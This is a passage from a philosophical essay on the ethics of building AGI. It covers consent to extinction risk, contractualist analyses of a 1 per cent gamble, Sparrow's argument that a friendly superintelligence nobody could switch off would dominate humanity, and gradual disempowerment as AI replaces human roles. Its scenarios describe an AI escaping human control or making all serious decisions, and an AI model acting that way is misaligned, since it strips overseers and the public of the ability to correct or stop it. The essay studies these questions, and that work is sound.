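Sven Ove Hansson's solution is reciprocity. He argues that everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions, but that this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them can use the roads. An AI company may endanger a farmer in Malawi who has no comparable permission to endanger its shareholders. The company could promise to share the gains from AGI in return, but the farmer would need some way to enforce that promise after the company had become far more powerful.

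Driving also differs from AGI in how easily people can avoid the risk. Someone who fears traffic can keep away from busy roads, but nobody could escape an extinction by moving away. As an alternative to AGI, *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* recommends that developers build specialised tools that leave people to set the goals. Engineers call this approach inherent safety, which means removing a hazard, for example by using materials that don't burn, instead of adding safeguards such as fire extinguishers. The extra risk of AGI would be much harder to justify if such tools could deliver most of the cures that people hope to get from it than if only AGI could deliver them.

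The difference in scale is less straightforward. A death in a car crash is as bad for the victim as a death in a global catastrophe, so the number of other victims does not strengthen any one person's complaint. But scale affects whether recovery is possible. After a crash, a court can compensate the family and engineers can redesign the junction, whereas a global catastrophe might leave no one able to do either.

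### A 1 per cent chance that everyone dies

Contractualism, a theory that T. M. Scanlon developed, offers a way to judge risks without giving everyone a veto. It holds that an act is right only if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism stresses that this differs from asking which principles everyone would agree to. A person can refuse unreasonably, for instance when every alternative would be much worse for someone else. Each person can object only to what a principle would mean for them, and these complaints don't add up across people, so no number of headaches can outweigh one death.

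It is less clear how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will suffer. The philosopher Johann Frick would judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, a view known as ex ante contractualism, which he defends in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, criticises the view and describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

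- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a separate 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves all but 1,000 children, and doctors know which ones it will fail.

Frick prefers Vaccine 2. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 then gives each child 8, and Vaccine 2 gives each child 9.99 on average. Even if a child dies, the doctors can say that they chose what was best for that child on the information they had. They cannot say this to the doomed children under Vaccine 3. Ex post contractualists, who judge by how people end up, choose Vaccine 1 because about 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

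Now suppose that an AGI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and otherwise gives each of them 60 more years of life instead of 40, as in the more modest version of Bostrom's model. Everyone's life expectancy rises by 19.4 years, so on Frick's approach nobody has a complaint against the launch. The launch would be in everyone's interest even if survivors gained only five extra months.

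The ex post approach would forbid the launch if each person faced a separate 1 per cent risk, as the children do with Vaccine 2. About 80 million people would then lose 40 years each, while nobody would lose more than 20 if the AGI stayed off. But in the AGI case everyone lives or dies together, and there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a country of 100 million people with a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all. Halving the risk saves 50 lives on average, but there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. She concludes that an ex post theorist should consider 100 million possible complaints and discount each by the improbability of the catastrophe. Her question is whether a philanthropist should pay to prevent such a risk or to treat ten dying patients, but the same method works for whether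 a company may create such a risk. Each person's complaint is 0.4 years against the launch (1 per cent of 40 years) and 19.8 years against not launching (99 per cent of 20 years).

| | Separate 1% risks | Everyone lives or dies together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that someone dies | Practically certain | 1% |
| Chance that humanity ends | Practically none | 1% |
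| Judged by prospects (Frick) | Permitted | Permitted |
| Judged by how people end up | Forbidden | Permitted, with Curran's discount |

So the ex post approach forbids the gamble that humanity is certain to survive and permits the one that might end it. There is some logic to this, because when the risks are separate, the survivors enjoy their 20 years as the result of a gamble that killed millions of others. Nobody gains from another person's death when everyone shares the same fate.

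Yet most people would probably find the shared gamble worse. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove for two people that increasing the correlation between their risks, while keeping each person's risk the same, makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. The AGI case is an extreme example. With separate risks, the number of deaths would almost certainly be within 30,000 of 80 million, but with a shared risk it would be either zero or eight billion. The economists add that it is not obvious society should be averse to catastrophes as such. Someone who values the survival of humanity has a clear reason to be averse to them, but contractualism excludes reasons like this that are not about what happens to any particular person.

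Rüger's main objection to Frick doesn't help an opponent of AGI. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, who will either kill the one in the weak box or slightly disfigure the other 25. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the victim, and Frick's approach implies that you should let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger thinks that whether you can see through the glass can't change what you should do. His objection is persuasive when someone is sure to die and we just don't know who, but a shared risk of extinction doesn't make anyone sure to die.

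*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third approach, which discounts complaints by the objective risk rather than the risk estimated from what people know. This could change the result for AGI. If a finished system already has goals that will lead it to kill everyone, the 1 per cent estimate reflects only its makers' ignorance, and everybody may have a complaint at nearly full strength. Nobody has much of a complaint if the system is safe, just as nobody had much of one against the nuclear test of 1945. The drawback is that developers could not know whether anyone had a serious complaint until they found out which kind of system they had.

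A gamble may need people's permission even if it is good for all of them. The surgeon in the alley could also say that he acted in the patient's best interest. A contractualist can allow for this by counting control over one's own life among the things people have reason to want. Someone might then reasonably reject a principle that lets strangers gamble on her behalf, even at good odds. But this makes the calculation in years of life incomplete, and a contractualist whose theory was meant to avoid vetoes has to explain why this reason does not give everyone a veto.

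### Deaths during a delay, and people who want the gamble

People also die during the wait for permission, as Bostrom's count of daily deaths was meant to show. Many old and ill people might accept a 1 per cent risk of death, or a much higher one, for a chance of a cure. Suppose that a patient has one year left and would gain 39 more if the launch succeeded. At a 1 per cent risk, she gains 38.6 years on average. A healthy man who has 40 years left and wants nothing from AGI loses an average of 0.4 years. If only the strongest complaint matters, he must face the risk because her complaint is stronger than his.

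One reply is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. Suppose a machine would cure every patient in a hospital but had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a gas that killed the whole town. Few people would let the hospital switch it on without asking the town, however many patients died in the meantime. The patients may risk their own lives, for example by trying an experimental drug, but they can't consent for their neighbours. The comparison in years treats the healthy man's complaint that the developer would endanger him as the same kind of complaint as the patient's that nobody will rescue her.

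This reply is better at justifying a developer's decision not to build AGI than a government's decision to ban it. A developer who doesn't build AGI merely fails to help the people it might have saved, but a government that bans it blocks their rescue, like a coastguard who turns back a lifeboat. The government can answer that AGI might kill everyone else, and that stopping someone from endangering others is an ordinary use of state power. But this answer requires a real danger. If the risk were one in a trillion, a ban would be indefensible, whether or not people had consented to it.

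The distinction also matters less when the people at risk are the same people who would benefit. In the case where everyone gains 20 years, the developer does not sacrifice one group for another, and the remaining objection is that nobody asked for their consent. The strength of that objection depends heavily on whether asking is possible.

Future people can't consent to AGI, but their lack of consent can't make it impermissible, because they haven't consented to a world without AGI either, or to anything else that living people do. If AGI killed everyone, they would never exist, and it is hard to say whom that would wrong. If it succeeded, the people born afterwards would mostly be different people from those who would have been born without it. The philosopher Corey Katz finds a tension in how Scanlon's contractualism treats such cases. The theory might condemn a choice because it can't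 be justified to a type of person, such as whoever is born next century, but the choice would then be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Future people may still have interests that a decision-maker should protect. But a demand for consent is mainly made on behalf of people now alive, and someone else has to consent for the children among them.

### What could stand in for consent

In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. Häggström explains that the same rule doesn't extend to a project that affects billions of people, because someone would always refuse, and the rule would then prohibit every such project in practice. Hansson thinks anything weaker should not be called "informed consent", since it denies people the right to opt out. Any substitute will therefore expose some people to a risk they have rejected.

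Philosophers have often appealed to hypothetical agreement. John Harsanyi and John Rawls both imagined people choosing a society without knowing what position they would have in it. Harsanyi's people know how common each position is and choose the society with the highest average well-being, so they would accept the 1 per cent gamble. Rawls's people know no probabilities and choose the society whose worst position is least bad. It is unclear whether they would reject a launch that might kill everyone, because the worst position in a world without AGI may be that of a child who dies in pain from a disease that AGI would have cured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful whether such thought experiments help with real risks, which people face knowing who they are. Even if both philosophers had favoured the launch, this would show only that it was reasonable to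 accept the risk, not that people had agreed to it.

A treaty allowing AGI would at least be an actual agreement. It could cover developers in several countries at once, and governments already accept many risks on their citizens' behalf. But many people live under governments they did not choose and can't remove, so their ruler's signature is little evidence of what they would accept. Citizens of countries that refused to sign would face the same danger. A treaty banning AGI would have a similar weakness, because it would bind patients who wanted to take the risk, but it would not expose anyone to a new risk of extinction.

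Häggström would prefer democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* similarly calls for strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence. Unlike hypothetical agreement, a vote records what people want rather than what a philosopher thinks they should want. It would also address both steps of the aggression argument, since voters could reject an AGI they thought was safe if they disliked its makers' plans.

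A national vote in the United States would not be enough, because American voters have no authority to accept a risk of death for the roughly 96 per cent of people who live elsewhere. A worldwide vote would solve that problem but still let a majority risk the lives of a minority. Most democracies limit what a majority may do to individuals, and the right not to be killed is the kind of right those limits protect.

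Voters would also disagree about how much risk is too much. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. If everyone had one, requiring unanimous consent would set the limit at the lowest in the world, and a majority vote would set it somewhere near the middle. Voters would need a trustworthy estimate of the risk, and experts don't agree on one. They would also need to know how many times they would be taking the risk, because, as Häggström warns, a risk that seems tolerable for one model adds up over many. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

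Elections can give a government authority over people who voted against it partly because those people can try to vote it out at the next election. If nobody could switch an AGI off after its launch, people who had voted against launching it would have no later chance to reverse the decision, and neither would voters who had changed their minds.

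## Living under a benevolent superintelligence

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people would be unfree under a superintelligence they could not switch off, simply because they would always depend on its goodwill. This objection would apply even if everyone on Earth had voted to launch the superintelligence and it turned out to be as kind as its makers had promised, in which case nobody could complain about the risk or a lack of consent.

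In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, observes that most people who fear such machines ask how to make them friendly. He calls this the problem of ensuring that AI does not eat us, and argues that solving it would still leave humans as pets. Some people would not mind, including Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who has said that he would like to be the family pet and be looked after all the time.

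### Power that nobody uses

Sparrow draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that goes back to ancient Rome. For the Romans, a slave whose master let him do whatever he liked was still a slave, because he needed the master's permission. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time. Even if the employer never does, the worker speaks only because the employer allows it.

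Pettit uses "interference" to mean removing one of a person's options, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A dominating agent can do these things more or less at will. Republicans call such power "arbitrary", meaning that nothing checks it, not that it is capricious or unfair.

The generous slave owner dominates his slaves even when he doesn't interfere with them. Interference can also occur without domination. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) gives the example of a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. When the friend makes him wait, the friend is interfering, but on the man's own terms. If the friend made him wait out of concern for his health, without such an agreement,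 that would be domination.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. People have strong reason to want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while another agent dominates them.
3. An agent dominates people if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices they could otherwise make.
4. A superintelligence would have that capacity over all humans, even if it were friendly.
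5. So people living under a friendly superintelligence would not be free.
6. So if AI research carries a real risk of producing a superintelligence, people have strong reason to halt it.

Sparrow's conclusion stops short of an absolute ban. He allows that people should perhaps agree to become AI's pets in some circumstances, but the benefits would have to be spectacular, and he does not say which would be enough. He would still regard the prospect as "threat rather than promise". He has no firm opinion on whether superintelligence is likely, and he notes that many computer scientists find the whole discussion silly.

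A large enough benefit could therefore outweigh the objection, so it doesn't rest on an absolute constraint. Whether it passes the best-case test depends on why people should want to be free. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) reports that republicans usually value freedom from domination because it contributes to well-being, while a minority, influenced by Kant, treat it as a matter of duty. If well-being is only how life feels, the objection disappears when everyone is content. It remains if well-being includes running one's own life, or if people have a right not to have a master.

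### Why kindness is not enough

Sparrow argues that power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. On this view, a friendly AI that people could not resist would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only for their own good.

A friendly AI might also ask people what they wanted and then do it, like a civil service with humanity as its parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but thinks that listening is only half of what freedom requires. A government must justify itself to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if its reasons don't convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to limit its power, so they would have to rely solely on its willingness to listen.

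The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine that never wants to harm people and never wants to change this about itself. He admits that it pushes republican ideas to their limits. He answers that the machine could still harm people if it wanted to, and that domination depends on what an agent can do, whatever its motives. For people to be free, the machine would have to be unable to act against them, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine with one would count as an agent.

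His doubt about agency is weak. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) points out that his readers are hopefully incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Republican theory can also accommodate a limit of this kind. In Simpson's account of Pettit's earlier work, a check in the powerful person's own mind can prevent domination if it is disabling, as a phobia is. A man too terrified of heights to climb a ladder has no power to break in through an upstairs window, but a man who merely thinks burglary is wrong still has that power.

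A superintelligence with something like a phobia of harming people might therefore not dominate them. But it would also need a phobia of meddling, because if it were only unable to act against people's interests as it understood them, it could still choose their careers for them or forbid them to smoke. Sparrow adds that a machine with fixed motives might have a fixed idea of what is good for people, which could come to differ from their own.

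### Pets and the eyeball test

Sparrow's comparison with pets makes the same point. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but can end that freedom at any time. Dogs and cats also try to please the people who feed them, and Sparrow expects that humans would try to please a superintelligence in case it turned against them. He says many women and employees already know what it is like to anticipate the wishes of someone who could make their lives difficult.

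Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for whether people are secure enough to be free. They pass if they can look one another in the eye and no one's power to interfere gives them good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow thinks humans would fail it with a superintelligence, because they would not be its equals and looking into its security cameras would not reassure them. He uses the test to measure whether people feel dominated, assuming that they usually judge their relationships correctly. Pettit's version depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, whatever they feel, so even people who adored the machine could fail it.

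The pet comparison is less persuasive in the best case, where everybody knows that the machine will always treat them well. Much of what Sparrow describes, such as the flattery, the anxiety and the difficulty of making plans, would then have no rational basis. But people would still live as they like only by the machine's permission, and Pettit thinks this matters in itself. In his view, a person in someone's power has reason to be concerned about the power itself as well as the probability of interference, however small that probability becomes.

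The usual examples of kind slave owners and employers cannot show that he is right, because any of them might stop being kind. Our dislike of the kind master may come partly from knowing this, and nobody has ever lived under a master who was certain to stay kind. Someone who feels no objection to such a master will probably reject premise 2, and repeating the story of the kind slave owner won't change their mind.

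### Luck's comparison with God

Luck uses an analogy with air travel to explain why the argument would matter so much if it succeeded. People board planes after weighing a small chance of a crash against a safe arrival. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without knowing the odds. Similarly, if life under a friendly superintelligence is bad, people can decide against building one without estimating the risk of extinction.

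Luck tests the argument by replacing the superintelligence with God. If we should want to be free, and therefore should not want anything to dominate us, then we should not want God to exist, because God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could stop him. The argument doesn't rely on a particular religion. Luck assumes only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI, and this God might never intervene. He finds that Sparrow's points about benevolence, consultation, agency and the eyeball test all apply to God as well. Anyone who would like God to exist must therefore reject one of the premises.

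Luck rejects the first. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. The aliens survive only if humanity's superintelligence can act against human interests, in which case it steps in and saves them. That future is better, so Luck thinks people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. He calls this being optimally free. As an everyday parallel, he cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

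The comparison with God weakens Sparrow's argument less than it first appears. People who don't want God to exist can accept the conclusion. Those who do want God to exist usually have in mind a being who is perfectly good by nature, not one that a company has trained and hopes is good. Wanting something to exist is also different from making it, so a believer who is glad to live under God could reasonably oppose a laboratory's building a substitute.

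The alien example is stronger, because it shows that domination could sometimes be worth accepting. But Sparrow already allows that something could outweigh the loss of freedom. Luck goes further and concludes that if a friendly superintelligence were bad, the loss of freedom to the right kind of agent would not be what made it bad. His examples don't support this. Luck himself writes that anyone who interferes to prevent harm must weigh the benefit against the loss of freedom, and Gheaus wants parents to choose the least dominating way of raising children. Both statements make sense only if there is something bad about domination even when it is justified.

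Parents are also an imperfect model because children grow up. Luck concedes that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he does not argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself. He is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. Apart from questioning Sparrow's point about agency, he does not dispute premise 4. His reply rules out only the idea that the argument could settle the matter without any weighing, as in the case of the hijacked plane.

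### Whether anyone is free already

A more general criticism threatens the theory of freedom that Sparrow uses. Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two could do it together. Lovett and Pettit add a case where two of the masters have already joined forces, and they disagree with Simpson about the other two cases.

| The masters | Do they dominate the slave? Simpson | Lovett and Pettit |
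|---|---|---|
| Two have joined forces and the third is kind | Yes | Yes |
| One wants a partner and the other two are kind | Yes | Only if the masters are already in a position to act together |
| All three are kind | Yes | Only if the masters are already in a position to act together |

Simpson defends his answer with the example of a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well. He could fight off one attacker but not several. In the example, all the villagers have come to reject caste, and none of them would attack him. He is safe only because they have changed their minds, and republicans insist that other people's goodwill doesn't make anyone free. If they are right, the villagers still dominate him, and any group that could overpower a person dominates that person, however friendly its members are.

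Republicans can't simply deny that unorganised groups have such power, because they rely on the people to keep the government in check through protest and, in extreme cases, revolution. Simpson argues that if the people can act together against a government, they can also act together against any individual. On this view, either the state dominates everyone or the people do, and republican freedom is impossible. The philosopher Niko Kolodny similarly objects that you would plausibly suffer interference if everyone else turned against you.

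If Simpson and Kolodny are right, Sparrow's fifth step is true but trivial, because people living under a superintelligence would be unfree, as everyone already is.

Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who runs through a park every evening. Any two of the many people who live nearby could overpower her. But even two who both wanted to attack her could not yet do so together, because each would first need to know that the other wanted it too, and they would need an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. Until then they are only a potential team. By contrast, if the customers of a café in a racist town all know that the others would help throw out a Black customer, they dominate him from the moment he walks in, whether or not anybody speaks.

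Pettit has since made the more general claim that an existing agent's ability to interfere with you is domination, while the possibility that such an agent will come into being is only a danger, which matters according to its probability. He also thinks that citizens can control a government without dominating one another, because their shared plans, such as voting, protesting and going to court, include none for singling out an individual. Similarly, drivers can all follow the rules of the road together without having the power to attack cyclists together.

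This reply works well for strangers in a park but less well for the three masters. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave might reasonably fear masters who do not yet dominate him but could easily organise themselves. Freedom from domination was attractive largely because it meant not having to fear or flatter anyone. If people can have it and still have good reason to flatter their neighbours, it is worth less than republicans suggested.

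The dispute weakens Sparrow's argument less than it weakens the theory behind it. A superintelligence would be a single agent that knew its own strength and needed no accomplices, so it would dominate people on either account. Many copies of one AI system would probably dominate people too, since they could easily know one another's aims and agree on a plan. Even if crowds already dominate everyone, a crowd takes time to gather and the police may disperse it, while nothing could stop a superintelligence.

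That answer makes the argument a comparison of degrees of domination, which creates another difficulty. *Domination and Democratic Legislation* argues that legislative authority always creates a new site of domination, even in a democracy, and that republicans should defend democratic procedures as the best way to minimise domination. Someone with that aim might welcome a superintelligence that protected workers from their employers, wives from their husbands and citizens from corrupt officials. Pettit once wondered, in a passage that Luck quotes, whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described. Sparrow could reply that a worker can leave an employer and voters can remove a government, but nobody could leave or remove the superintelligence. But he gives no way of comparing many limited masters with a single unlimited one, and a person trapped with a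 violent husband might not share his preference for the limited ones.

### An AGI with an off switch

Premise 4 is about a superintelligence that nobody can resist, but AGI need not be like that. A system that could do nearly all intellectual work might still run on computers that people could unplug. It would then be more like the friend with the key to the alcohol cabinet. It might refuse requests and enforce rules, but on terms that people had set and could change.

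An AGI wouldn't have to be conscious to dominate people. Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. An AGI that pursued goals in this way would be an agent even if it felt nothing. One that only answered questions might not be an agent, though the people who used its answers would be.

If the off switch works, the main worry is the people who control it. "Humans can switch it off" usually means that a few humans can, such as a company's directors or a government's security officials. An AGI that obeyed them perfectly would give them power over everyone else, and Sparrow's argument would apply to them with little change. He suspects that talk of friendly AI suits organisations with a great deal of power over the people who use their products. The specialised tools that some opponents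 of AGI prefer could create the same problem on a smaller scale.

Republicans can offer more protection against human masters than against a superintelligence, because they have spent centuries thinking about how to restrain rulers. Pettit would divide power between institutions that check one another, bind officials by general laws, and let citizens choose their representatives and challenge their decisions. His test for whether such arrangements are good enough is that people who dislike a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, should have good reason to think it was just tough luck and did not depend on anyone's hostility towards them. An AGI subject to courts and elected bodies might pass this test if those institutions still worked, but one controlled only by a company's board would almost certainly fail it.

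Kolodny would locate the problem in the human masters for a different reason. As Pettit describes his view, inferiority to another person is objectionable, and only natural persons can stand in that relation. If that is right, a superintelligence could not be our social superior, just as a corporation could not, and the pet comparison would be a mistake. The people who controlled an AGI could still make the rest of us their inferiors. Pettit also argues that goodwill can be enough to end subordination in Kolodny's sense, which would make a benevolent ruler much less objectionable than Sparrow thinks. An opponent of AGI who finds Kolodny more convincing than Pettit therefore has reason to worry less about benevolent machines and more about who owns them.

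### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose power without any single machine or company taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation, such as work, taxes and military service. As AI replaces humans in these roles, institutions will depend on people less, and voting and consumer choice may also become much less effective. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Changes in one area would reinforce changes in the others, until people could no longer recover their influence. Because this requires neither a sudden takeover nor a superintelligence, the argument applies to many forms of AGI that Sparrow's does not cover.

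Kulveit and co-authors make a mainly instrumental argument. They expect that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need, and most of the harm they fear follows from that. If governments and companies kept providing for everyone in comfort after they had ceased to need anyone, most of the argument would no longer apply. Kulveit and co-authors do count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, and a reader who thinks that losing control would be bad even in comfort can take this as a principled objection. But that reader needs a reason such as Sparrow's, because a forecast that people will lose influence does not explain why influence matters when life is good.

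Republican theory only partly supplies that reason. An economy has no will, and Lovett and Pettit hold that social structures dominate people only indirectly, by enabling some agent to do so. Pettit discusses a small version of the problem, where a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills worthless. This may be nobody's fault, but others could exploit the workers' poverty, so he wants the state to provide for them. His solution depends on citizens being able to control the state, and they would lose that ability if the state no longer needed their taxes or feared their protests. Its officials, or the AI systems that replaced them, could then interfere in people's lives at will. Even a generous state would then be in the position of the kind master, without anyone having intended it.

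## Changing human nature and removing human limits

People who kept full control of an AGI could still use it to remake themselves. They could ask it to stop ageing, double their memory or copy their minds onto computers. Transhumanists hope for such changes. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a study by theologians who advise the Vatican, describes transhumanism as the belief that people can and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, especially ageing and death. Some critics think such changes would be wrong even if they were safe and available to everyone.

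The complaint that AGI would change human nature has three versions, each of which combines a premise about AGI with a premise about value.

| Complaint | Premise about AGI | Premise about value |
|---|---|---|
| Altered bodies and minds | AGI will lead people to redesign human bodies and minds | People have strong reason to leave the basic human design alone |
| An altered human condition | AGI will end or greatly reduce ageing, dependence and vulnerability | A life with these limits has some worth that a life without them lacks |
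| A wrong attitude | People want AGI because they want to master what they should accept as given | That attitude is wrong, and so is acting on it |

The human condition can change while human bodies stay the same. A robot nurse, for example, could free old people from depending on their children. The objection to the attitude behind building an AGI does not depend on any prediction, so it would apply even to people who tried to build one and failed.

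Most of the philosophers behind these complaints were not writing about AI. Jürgen Habermas, Michael Sandel, Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama wrote about biotechnology, such as genetic engineering and mood-altering drugs, while Hans Jonas wrote about modern technology in general. Anyone who uses their arguments against AGI has to add the premise in the middle column.

### Altered bodies and minds

Fukuyama, an American political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a shared human nature. He says that beneath accidental differences such as wealth and skin colour, people share an essential quality, which he calls Factor X, that entitles everyone to the same basic respect. He identifies it with the whole that reason, language and emotion form together, and he fears that engineers who changed any of these could destroy it. When *Foreign Policy* asked him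 in 2004 for the world's most dangerous idea, he chose transhumanism and asked what rights enhanced people would claim over those they had left behind.

If Fukuyama's worry is that enhanced people would mistreat the rest, it disappears in the best case. His worry that equality would lose its foundation, which he calls Factor X, is principled but less convincing. People already differ greatly in intelligence and temperament. If a mathematical genius and a man who cannot learn to read both have Factor X, it is hard to see why a better memory would remove it. Also, his argument applies to AGI only if AGI would produce enhanced humans, or if the AGIs themselves were the superior beings claiming extra rights.

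The German philosopher Habermas argues in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that people can treat one another as equals only if each can see herself as the author of her own life. This objection does not depend on how different the enhanced would be. Suppose parents choose their daughter's genes to make her a musician. She can resist piano lessons but not the genes they chose for her, and she can never choose theirs. Habermas thinks that allowing this would damage humanity's understanding of itself as made up of free and equal persons. He would still permit parents to prevent a serious disease, because they can safely presume that the child would agree.

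This objection passes the best-case test because it applies even if the daughter is healthy, successful and fond of the piano. Critics reply that nobody chooses her own genes, and that leaving them to chance makes a child no freer. Habermas can answer that genes left to chance don't reflect anyone else's plans for her. That is a good answer when parents design a child for a particular career. It is much weaker when they give her a stronger immune system or a better memory, which would help her with almost any plan of her own.

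An adult who asks an AGI for a memory drug remains the author of her own life, so Habermas's argument does not apply to her. It would apply if parents used AGI to design their children. It might also apply if a company's AI tutor raised a child from infancy and shaped her wishes so thoroughly that she could never question them. Building an AGI does not by itself lead to either case. One could also object that somebody else chose the AGI's desires, but that objection would be on behalf of the AGI, like Bales's objection to willing servants.

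The argument from Jonas, a German-born philosopher, needs the fewest extra premises. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had given people power over the whole future, so ethics needed a new rule. People should act so that the effects of their actions "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He included the word "genuine" because he wanted to rule out humanity's survival in a degraded form as well as its extinction.

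Jonas connects genuine human life with responsibility. Humans are the only beings we know of who can answer for what they do, and he thinks their first duty is to ensure that such beings continue to exist. On this reading, a woman who lives for 300 years and has an excellent memory could be as genuinely human as anyone alive today. But if people let an AGI make every serious decision, their descendants might lose the capacity for responsibility even if nobody altered a gene. Jonas's rule therefore counts more heavily against dependence on AGI than against enhancement. It would not count against an AGI that answered scientific questions and left people to decide what to do.

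Jonas's rule is also close to a constraint. He held that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity. He allowed leaders to take extreme risks to prevent a terrible evil, but not for the sake of progress. He would therefore not allow a developer to take such risks to make a comfortable world more comfortable, however large the promised gains.

### Ageing, dependence and vulnerability

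In "L'Chaim and Its Limits" (2001), Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argues that one human limit, mortality, is good for people. He says that knowing their time is short makes people take their lives seriously and love beautiful things because they will not last. Mortality also lets people act nobly, since nobody who cannot die can give up their life for others. He also asks whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing 25 per cent more games.

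Kass's argument counts most against immortality, which AGI would not provide. Under Bostrom's assumptions, people who never aged would live for about 1,400 years on average, and accidents and violence would still kill them. A firefighter with a thousand years ahead of her would risk more by entering a burning house than a firefighter does now, so there would be at least as much room for courage. It is harder to say whether people would take life as seriously, but global life expectancy has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to more than 70 today, largely because fewer children die, and people do not obviously take their lives less seriously than their great-grandparents did. Kass could reply that the longest lives have hardly lengthened, so his prediction is still untested.

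Whether Kass's objection holds in the best case depends on what goes wrong in a very long life. If the problem is boredom, the objection no longer applies once we assume that people enjoy themselves. If a long and pleasant life would lack some worth that a short one has, the objection remains, but someone who finds such a life appealing may simply disagree, and Kass has no independent way to show her that she is mistaken.

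Jonas also objected that a world with very few deaths can have only very few births, unless its population keeps growing. He valued the arrival of people who see everything for the first time. If eight billion people each lived for 1,400 years, a stable population would have room for about 5.7 million births a year, compared with roughly 130 million now. This objection applies even though everyone alive might be perfectly happy in a world with hardly any children. But the value of having children around is something to weigh against the lives that life extension would save, and few parents would let a child die of leukaemia to make room for another.

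In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that everyone relies on other people's care in infancy, illness and old age, and that people learn some of the most important virtues by giving and receiving it. AGI could change this more directly than biotechnology could, because people would depend less on one another and more on a machine that nursed, advised and comforted them. Someone who follows MacIntyre can therefore object to AGI without mentioning human enhancement. A society could choose to keep human care, though care that nobody needs may not teach the same virtues.

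### The wish for mastery

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel argues that the most troubling thing about enhancement is the drive for mastery it expresses, which he thinks arguments about safety, fairness and freedom overlook. He thinks people should appreciate their talents as gifts, since talents are not wholly a person's own doing. Parents, in particular, should be open to whatever child they have instead of choosing its traits. He does not object to curing disease, because he sees medicine as restoring a person's natural capacities rather than overriding them.

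Sandel also argues that a sense of giftedness supports solidarity. People who know that their health and talents are partly luck have a reason to share with those who were less lucky. They also pool their risks through insurance because none of them knows who will fall ill. If everyone could choose their genes, the successful might come to think they owed nothing to anyone. This part of his case is a prediction, and it would be wrong if people remained just as generous.

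The rest of Sandel's case faces the philosopher Frances Kamm's 2005 objection that a bad attitude does not by itself make an act wrong. A surgeon who operates out of vanity should still operate. Kamm also points out that people who want to enhance themselves may want the result, such as a better memory, and not mastery for its own sake. Sandel can reply that he is worried about the habits of a whole society, not individual motives. But those habits are only one consideration, and they might be worth accepting for the sake of enough cures.

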